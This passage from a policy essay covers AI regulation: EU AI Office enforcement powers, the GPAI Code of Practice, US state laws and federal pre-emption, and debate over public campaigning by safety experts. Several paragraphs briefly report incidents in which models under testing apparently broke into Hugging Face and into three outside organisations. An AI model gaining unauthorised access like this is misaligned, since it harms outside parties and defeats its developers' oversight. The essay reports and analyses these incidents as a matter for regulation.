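The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, loss of control and help with weapons (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). They can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

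Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the office can use in sequence:

- **Information.** It can demand technical documents and other evidence of compliance.
- **Evaluation.** If the information is insufficient, or the office's scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
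- **Measures.** It can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and in the most extreme case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The highest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to provide information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

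The detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let evaluators ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so that the company cannot learn from them how the evaluators test. In urgent cases, if a model appears to breach the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings. This is fairly close to the power to block releases that Dario Amodei wanted for an American agency, but the Commission does not approve models in advance and needs an apparent breach before it can act.

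The first serious test of these powers began in summer 2026, with the Hugging Face break-in and a second incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. This is good evidence for the argument from compulsion, because two companies that describe themselves as committed to safety had cooperated and the regulator still thought it needed more than they had chosen to give.

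In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the AI Act covers internal testing

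Some lawyers think the Commission has no case. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. Both companies were running tests when their models escaped, so on this reading the Act did not apply, whatever damage the models might have done. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, so it is unlikely to cover an escape.

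The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission might also argue that the exclusion ends once a model is on sale, so that the Act covers later tests of the same model, though this argument would not apply to a model that a company had never released.

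If the lawyers are right, the EU's law on frontier AI has the same weakness that Cihon found in standards, because it covers products but not what happens inside the laboratory. This would be a drafting fault, which the EU could fix by amending the Act. California's law expressly covers internal use, but its penalties are far smaller than the EU's.

### Whether public bodies can understand and keep up with AI

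Most lawmakers do not understand the technology, as opponents of legislation often argue, but they can give the technical work to an agency that employs people who do. The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to a Scientific Panel. On 9 October 2026 it convened a special meeting of the panel on loss of control, on whether people can still monitor models, and on AI that improves itself. Legal access also builds expertise, because an official who can inspect a model's weights and internal tests will learn things that a company's representative on a standards committee may have commercial reasons to withhold.

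Staffing is the harder problem, because a right to inspect model weights is of little use to a regulator that can't hire enough people to inspect them. Pisonero Hernández reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on safety in June 2026. Christoph cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, despite its doubts about industry-led standards, expected government overseers to lack knowledge of both the technology and the social groups it affects.

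Critics also point out that statutes become outdated. SB 53 identifies frontier models by the computing power used in training, but developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller developers might later pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need to pass another law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the bill covered. The bill's supporters gave up this provision to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

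Slow updating is partly a political choice, because legislatures can let regulators change the rules. New York gave its regulator broad power to write rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can change that figure without a new statute. Delegation keeps the rules current but moves decisions away from elected legislators, whose involvement is one of the main reasons to prefer a law.

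Jurisdiction is a harder limit to overcome. The AI Office has little power over a laboratory that does no business in the EU, even if the laboratory's model could harm Europeans. National law is therefore incomplete, but voluntary standards would not necessarily do better, since they cannot compel such a laboratory either.

### Whether weak laws give false comfort

A weak law can also do harm if it persuades voters and legislators that they have dealt with the problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) gave reasons to worry about this. The advocacy group preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, because that version required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a company can comply by writing an undemanding framework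 and following it. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest "large developer".

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that publication lets outsiders compare frameworks and criticise the poor ones, and that the law punishes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A modest statute also creates offices and reporting channels that a later one can use. Cihon had the same hope for modest standards, but so far there is little evidence for it in either state. California dropped its bill's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. New York then brought most of its law's text closer to California's, though it kept a faster reporting deadline and a dedicated regulator.

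Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted a federal law that would let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. Regulators could then raise the minimum requirements over time without a new act of Congress.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state laws that conflict with it. SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. State legislatures can therefore write AI safety rules only as long as Congress allows them to.

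Opponents of state AI laws have tried to block them through Congress and the executive branch. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order could not repeal the laws, because only the Constitution, Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it can pre-empt state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move since then and maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

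Congress can preempt state AI laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

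The draft shows that pre-emption does not always mean weaker rules. It would make audits compulsory in every state, including California, whose lawmakers had dropped that requirement. The risk to safety comes from a federal law that removes the state rules and puts little in their place, because the states could not then fill the gap.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law of either kind. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected that November's midterm elections would leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but might lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Developers have to prepare for the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, without knowing how long it will stay in force.

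## The case for laws that set goals and leave the details to others

A middle position is for the legislature to set the aims and penalties in a statute and have people with more expertise write the details. Those experts can then revise the details without a new law.

This leaves open who should write the details. The candidates differ in who controls the text and in what happens if nobody writes an adequate one.

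| | Who drafts | Who approves | Legal effect | If drafting fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmonised standard** (EU) | Experts in CEN and CENELEC committees | National standards bodies, then the Commission | Presumption of conformity | The Commission can write common specifications |
| **Code of practice** (EU) | For the first code, independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office | The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents member states | Signatories can use it to show compliance, but get no presumption | The Commission can write "common rules" |
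| **Common specifications** (EU) | The Commission | The Commission, with a committee of member states | Presumption of conformity | The Act's general wording applies alone |
| **Agency rule** (US) | A public agency | The agency, subject to court review | Binding | The statute applies alone |
| **Licensed private regulator** (proposed) | Private organisations | The government that licenses them | Varies by proposal | The government withdraws the licence |

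### Why the EU used a code for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the Parliament each added some after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, the French, German and Italian governments objected to imposing untested rules on these models. They wanted codes of conduct, perhaps followed by European standards. The negotiators wrote codes of practice into the final text.

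A code also suited the timetable. The duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year after the Act entered into force, and the Act required a code to be ready by 2 May 2025. A standards committee could hardly have met that date. JTC 21 began work in 2021 and did not finish its first standard for the Act until 2026.

The code was meant to be temporary. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe it as a way to help companies comply "while external bodies develop the technical standards". But the Commission's 2025 request to those bodies covers only high-risk systems, so the code may have to stay in use for a long time.

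### Who wrote the code

The AI Office planned to work in private but opened the process after public and political pressure, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. It appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to lead the drafting. Nine of them wrote the chapter on safety and security, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists their roles. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance inside companies. One of her vice-chairs was Markus Anderljung, a co-author of O'Keefe's 2022 proposal on safety standards.

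More than 1,400 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part, according to the European Commission. Nearly 1,000 attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and received 354 written submissions on the first alone. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants were mostly limited to written comments and large meetings where few could speak. The number of commitments on safety and security fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final version, published on 10 July 2025.

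The chairs had more freedom than the leaders of a standards committee because they did not need consensus, and they kept some rules that many participants opposed. But they could not ignore the large developers, because a voluntary code would have achieved little if none of those developers had signed it.

### What the safety and security chapter requires

The chapter applies to models that pose systemic risk under the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, says the chapter was written on the assumption that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

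Suppose a developer is assessing whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. It must first have a written framework that defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached. The framework describes the safeguards the developer would need at each tier and estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier reached so far. Before release, the developer tests the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case, for example, the tests missed some of the model's capabilities. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

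The developer explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report is normally due by the time of release and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

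CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" and would improve safety if companies adopted it widely. But the text leaves a lot to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is entirely about one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and includes a checklist for what the code was meant to clarify.

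The chapter also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI had signed the code before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Yet Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to the Chinese journalist Gao Ya's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The complaint does not prove that OpenAI broke its commitment, because the company may have reported the incident confidentially or concluded that it did not qualify. But the AI Office could not have fined OpenAI when the news came out in July, because the office's enforcement powers began in August.

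The break-in also exposed a legal weakness. The chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release, which the Act may exempt. But the Commission says the code imposes no obligations beyond those in the Act. A company facing a fine over internal testing could therefore rely on the exemption, even if it had promised in the code to manage the risk.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

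Some 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). On the same day, the AI Office and the AI Board confirmed that the code was adequate. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

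A signatory gets less protection than a company that follows a harmonised standard, because the code carries no presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the main benefits of signing are practical. The AI Office concentrates on whether a signatory keeps its commitments, which makes supervision more predictable. The Commission can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine.

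A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Meta can't ignore the code entirely, because the AI Office will still use it as a reference point.

Signatories can withdraw at any time, and when the code changes, the Commission has to invite them to sign again. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years. The Commission could make the code harder to avoid by giving it "general validity" throughout the EU, but the Act is unclear about what that would mean for companies that had refused to sign.

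Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, argued that the code's success would depend on whether the EU had the will and capacity to enforce it. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. That suggests some will to enforce, though nobody yet knows whether the office would fine a signatory that followed the code's wording but managed a risk badly.

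### Common specifications

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write the technical detail itself, in common specifications, if two conditions are met. First, it must have asked the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered a standard that does not fit the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. Second, there must be no suitable standard cited in the *Official Journal* or likely to be cited there within a reasonable time.

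Companies that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow a harmonised standard. A company can use another method if it shows that the result is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specifications.

By February 2026 the standards for high-risk systems were badly delayed, but the European Commission still had no plan to use this power. It told the Ombudsman that the standards process reflected the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, and that it wanted to keep supporting JTC 21. It also thought it could fill the gaps with guidance. The Commission may also have lacked the staff. About a dozen officials had reviewed the draft standards in February 2025, and writing replacements would have taken far more work than commenting on drafts. In the end the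 EU postponed the rules. Gao reports that those for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027.

Article 41 also covers general-purpose models, but the Commission has not asked for a harmonised standard on them, so it can't yet use that article to write common specifications. If the code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules under a separate article. That possibility gave developers a reason to help with the code, since they would have had less influence over rules the Commission wrote alone.

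### AI safety institutes

Government AI safety institutes, which study and test advanced models, could also help write the details. Fort argued in 2024 that they were well placed to do so because they combined technical expertise with public authority. Unlike ISO and IEC, they also did not need to earn money by selling standards.

Fort compared three groups of countries through which the institutes could work. She scored each on expertise, responsiveness (how quickly it could write and revise standards), and legitimacy (how widely countries and other interested parties would take part and accept the result).

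| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety (ten countries and the EU) | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting how models work |

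The scores are Fort's own judgements. She expected a small group of like-minded governments to agree quickly but thought China and others might reject the result. Talks between the United States and China could build trust, though they would leave out most of the world and much of civil society. SC 42 has a broad membership, but its national standards bodies are generalists, so Fort suggested that the institutes advise them. She thought the three approaches could run in parallel, with the smallest group later submitting its standards to SC 42.

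Fort assigned safety thresholds to the like-minded group because its members have similar values and appetites for risk. The most political standards would therefore come from the group that scored lowest for legitimacy.

Since then, governments have moved the institutes away from this plan. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In June the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models, but its tasks now include protecting American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and securing American dominance of international AI standards. That makes it an unlikely partner for the EU in writing common safety thresholds. In December 2025 the institutes' international network took a new name, which drops the word "safety" and emphasises measurement and evaluation. China did launch its own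 counterpart to the institutes in February 2025, though, which removes one practical obstacle to the second approach.

Shared methods of measurement would still be valuable. The EU code also gives the network a small role. When companies identify risks, they must take account of information from the network if the AI Office has endorsed it for that purpose.

### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation. They argued that legislatures lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation does not make companies answerable to the public. Under their proposal, a government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy supervision from one of these regulators.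 Competing for customers would give the regulators a reason to develop cheaper and better methods, and the government would only have to supervise the regulators.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities while the issuers paid their fees. To guard against this, Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to check results and withdraw licences from regulators that fail. This could work for self-driving cars, because officials can compare the number of crashes under each regulator. It is much less convincing for catastrophic risks, since a negligent regulator might have a perfect record until the first disaster.

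California considered a voluntary version in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The bill would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Early versions gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That would have weakened one of the few existing pressures on developers in exchange for a certificate from an organisation they had chosen. A later version had a new state commission designate these organisations, and called them independent verification organisations. The legislature did not pass the bill in 2025 and enacted SB 53 instead.

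The FINRA-style body that Demis Hassabis proposed in 2026 would also be a private regulator, but it would be the only one. Companies could not choose a more lenient regulator, but the body would also have no competitors pushing it to improve.

### Whether delegating the details delegates the politics

Critics of the middle position argue that nobody can separate technical details from political choices, so a legislature that delegates the details also delegates those choices. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* (2025) made this argument about a draft of the EU code, whose policy choices it described as hidden. Torchio and Goodger likewise considered the code only "seemingly technical".

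The treatment of acceptable risk supports them. The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how much risk may remain. Legislators left that decision about public danger to the code's chairs, who were appointed experts and did not set a limit either. Instead, the code has each company creating the danger define its own criteria and justify them to the AI Office.

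The experts made other political choices themselves. Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It must do the same for a threat to fundamental rights only if its own analysis finds the threat systemic. The AI Office seemed unsure who should decide such things, and noted in the second draft that some of the text on systemic risk might belong in its own guidelines.

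Voters who dislike these choices would have trouble knowing whom to blame. The chairs wrote the text, the companies signed it, and the AI Office and the member states approved it, but nobody held a formal vote on the draft. Most of the chairs worked at institutions outside the EU, and until July 2030 the chairs need the AI Office's permission to disclose details of the drafting.

Supporters of delegation can reply that someone must interpret a general duty, and that without a code each company would do so alone and in private. The chairs published their drafts and consulted members of the European Parliament in every round. The AI Office and the member states could have rejected the result, and the Commission could then have written its own rules.

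These are real safeguards, but they mostly let officials reject a text, which is hard to do when a deadline is close and there is no replacement. The Commission also says that it can check whether a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements, but has no power to interfere in the technical content beyond that.

A better reply is that legislatures could delegate less. They could decide how much risk is acceptable, or give that decision to officials who answer to them, and leave experts to work out how to measure the risk. Hadfield and Clark's proposal and the American four-fifths rule on employment discrimination both depend on this division of labour.

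Catastrophic AI risks are harder to handle this way because nobody can estimate them precisely. If a law allowed a one-in-a-million yearly chance of disaster, the experts who chose the estimation method would largely determine which models passed. The code avoids the problem by accepting risk scores as vague as "moderate". But legislators don't need precise probabilities to make some of the important decisions themselves. For example, they could name the capabilities that a company may not release without specified safeguards and decide which public official can grant an exception.

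## The dispute over whether AI safety experts should argue their case in public

Bills attract reporters and lobbyists, while few outsiders read a standards body's drafts. Experts who share the fear of public debate that Cihon noted therefore have a reason to prefer standards bodies, even if a law would be stronger, though those who think safety rules need voters' support have a reason to favor legislation.

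In this dispute, the insider approach means seeking safety policy through private advice, expert committees and direct contact with officials and companies. Public campaigning means persuading and organising voters and speaking in open forums. The two approaches do not correspond exactly to standards bodies and legislatures, because experts can also work on legislation in private.

### How small the experts' public part has been

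In 2023 and 2024, a US Senate subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, at which 21 people testified. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, says that industry representatives were ten of the sixteen participants, which does not fit the total of 21. Industry supplied just under half or nearly two-thirds of the witnesses, depending on the total used. Two well-known academics who worry about catastrophic risk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also testified. Both had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen".

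Leach argues that senators adopted the industry's optimism but dropped its caveats. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI's systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". These quotations show that senators were hearing the industry's account of the technology, though a few quotations cannot show where a senator's opinions came from.

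Safety researchers played an even smaller part in a House hearing on AI regulation in May 2025. R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation* lists the witnesses as an executive of the US Chamber of Commerce, a fellow of the institute (which favours free markets), an investor, and one witness for the Democrats. Comparable counts for written consultations do not seem to exist.

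The experts who stay silent probably do not all share one warning. In summer 2024 a team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and first reported the results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team complained that a few powerful people were drowning out a wide range of views, according to Tech Brew (2025). In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) add that these people tend to highlight extreme promises and threats. Karanam, a member of the team, reported in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most of the researchers surveyed did not share the worry about human extinction. AI has advanced a great deal since the survey, and some of them may have changed their minds. But if many more AI researchers spoke in public, legislators would probably hear more disagreement about extinction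 and more about other harms.

### Why so few speak

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. From about 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and similar companies restricted what their staff could publish, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much AI safety work. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Some researchers avoided projects they did not expect to pass this review.

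Researchers at non-profits have more freedom, but many depend on a small circle of donors and have friends, partners or former colleagues at AI companies. Transformer found that people generally handled these ties in good faith, but a researcher who might need access to a company's models, or a job there, still has a reason to be polite about the company.

Charity law also discourages public campaigning. American charities that choose the spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, however large they are, and at most a quarter of their allowance on urging the public to contact legislators about a bill. Work on technical standards does not count as lobbying. The rules therefore favour private meetings with legislators over public campaigns for legislation, and work on standards committees over both. They still allow a charity to warn the public about AI in general, and its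 staff to speak as private citizens.

In universities, the obstacle was reputation. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on alignment (making AI act in accordance with human values) as "very fringe". Many safety researchers responded by leaving academic publishing and writing for one another online. When Krueger asked why they avoided the usual journals and conferences, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

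Some of the experts' silence was deliberate. In 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are people outside the field) argued that the movement had excluded the public "by design". The movement's members believed that a small group of very able people could solve the problem, and feared that political attention would set off a race to build the technology. Changing this strategy would not remove the other obstacles. For example, an OpenAI employee who became convinced that campaigning works would still need lawyers to approve a blog post.

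### The case for the insider approach

The arguments for working quietly rest on four mechanisms, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

If voters come to associate AI safety with one party, the other may reject it for that reason alone. Some supporters of public campaigning share this fear. *The current AI strategic landscape* favors a movement that engages everyone, but warns of serious trouble if AI becomes an issue of left against right, and predicts that this will "almost inevitably" happen. But working privately offers limited protection. Safety advocates worked closely with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order, which made developers report safety tests. Republicans opposed it anyway, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Finding sponsors from both parties for each bill is probably a better safeguard than avoiding publicity.

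**Crude or symbolic rules.** Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the fullest version of this argument in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He argued that people join a movement for a few specific demands and treat any change to them as betrayal, while useful AI policy changes quickly because the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed threshold of training computation, would by then have been campaigning for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. The leaders of an AI movement would find it hard to justify a similar change of course because they couldn't measure a fall in the risk of extinction.

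Leicht also expected other causes to take over the movement, because it would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and large technology companies to attract enough people. Politicians could then satisfy those people with laws that did nothing about catastrophic risk. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes almost the opposite obstacle, which is that striking Hollywood writers, communities fighting data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence have so little in common that they may never form one movement.

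Campaigners can answer the first part of Leicht's argument by copying laws that set goals and leave the details to others. Voters would demand a result, such as proof that a model is safe before its release, and experts would keep the rules up to date. This does not answer the fear of capture, because what voters demand may also change.

**Encouraging the race.** Telling people that AI could become immensely powerful may make them want it. Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) warned of the dangers and helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. In 2023, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied the argument to governments. The author expected intelligence agencies to hear points about what AI can do "ten times louder" than points about its dangers. (The author has since added that the post no longer fully represents the author's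 views.)

OpenAI's founding is good evidence that a warning can attract builders, though a private conversation with a wealthy technologist might have had the same effect. This argument against public warnings was much stronger in 2014 than it is now, when governments and investors already know that AI is valuable. It still applies to the details of what a warning says. The LessWrong author objected to a campaign group's page about AI hacking "literally everything", partly because it might attract investment in cyberweapons, and persuaded the group to make changes.

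Leicht worried that AI safety experts would lose credibility and access because officials would blame the whole field for the behaviour of its most extreme members. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates by making them look reasonable, but only if people see the two groups as clearly separate. Leicht doubted that people would see them that way in AI, because the same donors might fund both. There is some evidence for his concern. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, dismissed John Sherman as its head of public engagement after about two weeks, when clips emerged of him saying that burning down the laboratories would be a "proper reaction" to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and the campaign group PauseAI had to condemn the attack because the man police arrested had reportedly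 posted in its online chat.

Manufactured support could also discredit genuine support. When thousands of people call a senator's office, the senator cares less about their votes than about what the calls suggest about wider public opinion, and calls organised by donors are weaker evidence of that. Leicht thought that the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 partly because senators believed the opposition was spontaneous, and that officials would dismiss similar protests once they could trace them to safety funders.

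Another reason to work from the inside is that technical knowledge earns influence. During the 2023 debate over a pause, Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, described in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* two ways the safety community might develop. In one, it knew more about the most advanced models than anyone else, which attracted the most talented young researchers. By 2024 he was more worried about how such a community looked from outside, and complained that it relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals.

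Leicht accepts that the public should take part in the debate, and recommends groups that speak for a real constituency on one issue, such as artists on copyright or young people on online abuse. He objects to donors deliberately building a broad safety movement.

### The case for public campaigning

Alex McCoy, of the political advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will address AI one way or another, and that organised constituencies will decide what it does. If AI safety experts stay out of politics, he said, their "concerns will be left out". An expert's private advice gives a legislator a reason to think a measure is wise, but not the protection that voters can provide against a well-funded opponent at the next election.

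Campaigners also deny that working quietly keeps opponents away. Large technology companies employ lobbyists who would notice any serious bill long before it passed. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that AI investors and executives support, has reported raising more than $75 million. Campaigns may appear to provoke opposition only because both begin when someone introduces a bill.

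If AI safety experts avoid hearings, others may define the problem before officials ask for the experts' advice, as an earlier debate over privacy suggests. Leach cites Waldman's finding that, in more than fifteen hearings before one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020, technology executives presented privacy as a matter of users controlling their own data. Under this view, companies that collected the data had to do little. The Federal Trade Commission's work also reflected this view, and its guidance often adopted the industry's own best practices.

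Some campaigners argue that if AI might kill people or take their jobs, people have a right to hear about it from those who expect it, and to have a say in what happens. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, said that a field with so few people from countries like India could not know what people there wanted. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) proposes meeting people as equals in unions, churches and town halls. The right-to-know argument does not depend on whether campaigning produces better laws, so evidence that it produces worse ones would not refute the argument. Insiders can fairly reply that governments take private advice from experts on most subjects, but keeping quiet specifically to avoid a public reaction is harder to defend.

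Secrecy can also make honest people look suspicious. Ngo wrote in 2024 that outsiders cannot easily judge stated motives "when they tend to lead to the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". A group that says AI is dangerous while funding AI companies, placing its members in government and avoiding the press looks much the same whether it wants safety or control. Another researcher, Daniel Filan, asked what people would think if climate campaigners had founded the three biggest oil companies.

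It is still unclear how a campaign should treat extinction. Sherman wants to reach it by "side roads", starting with parents worried about their children and neighbours worried about data centres. McCoy attributes problems with jobs and surveillance to the same cause, a small group of executives who hold power without accountability. Under both approaches, most supporters would join for reasons other than catastrophic risk, which is a large part of what Leicht fears.

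### The argument about concealed motives

A third group thinks the harm comes from experts hiding their real reason for wanting rules. On this view, if an expert who privately expects human extinction talks to a politician only about deepfakes or biased software, the politician gets a misleading account of the problem and is likely to write the wrong law.

The 2023 LessWrong post described how this could happen. Advocates persuade legislators to act on a limited danger, such as chatbots that help people make biological weapons. The companies solve that problem and go on training more powerful models. The advocates then ask for much stricter limits, and have to explain why they never mentioned their main concern. By then the officials who administer the law believe it has worked, and the companies can say they have met every requirement.

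*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), by Nate Soares, makes a similar case from experience. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns AI could cause human extinction. He argued that California's SB 1047 asked for little more than annual safety reports. No one who really thought everyone might die would propose so little, in his view, so politicians took the bill for an ordinary attempt to regulate an industry.

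Soares cited the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, as evidence that frankness works. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked for an endorsement, five gave strong praise and one gave a qualified statement. This is a small sample from an author promoting a book, and Soares acknowledged that most elected officials had declined to comment, though some praised it privately. The endorsements still count against the idea that serious people will not listen.

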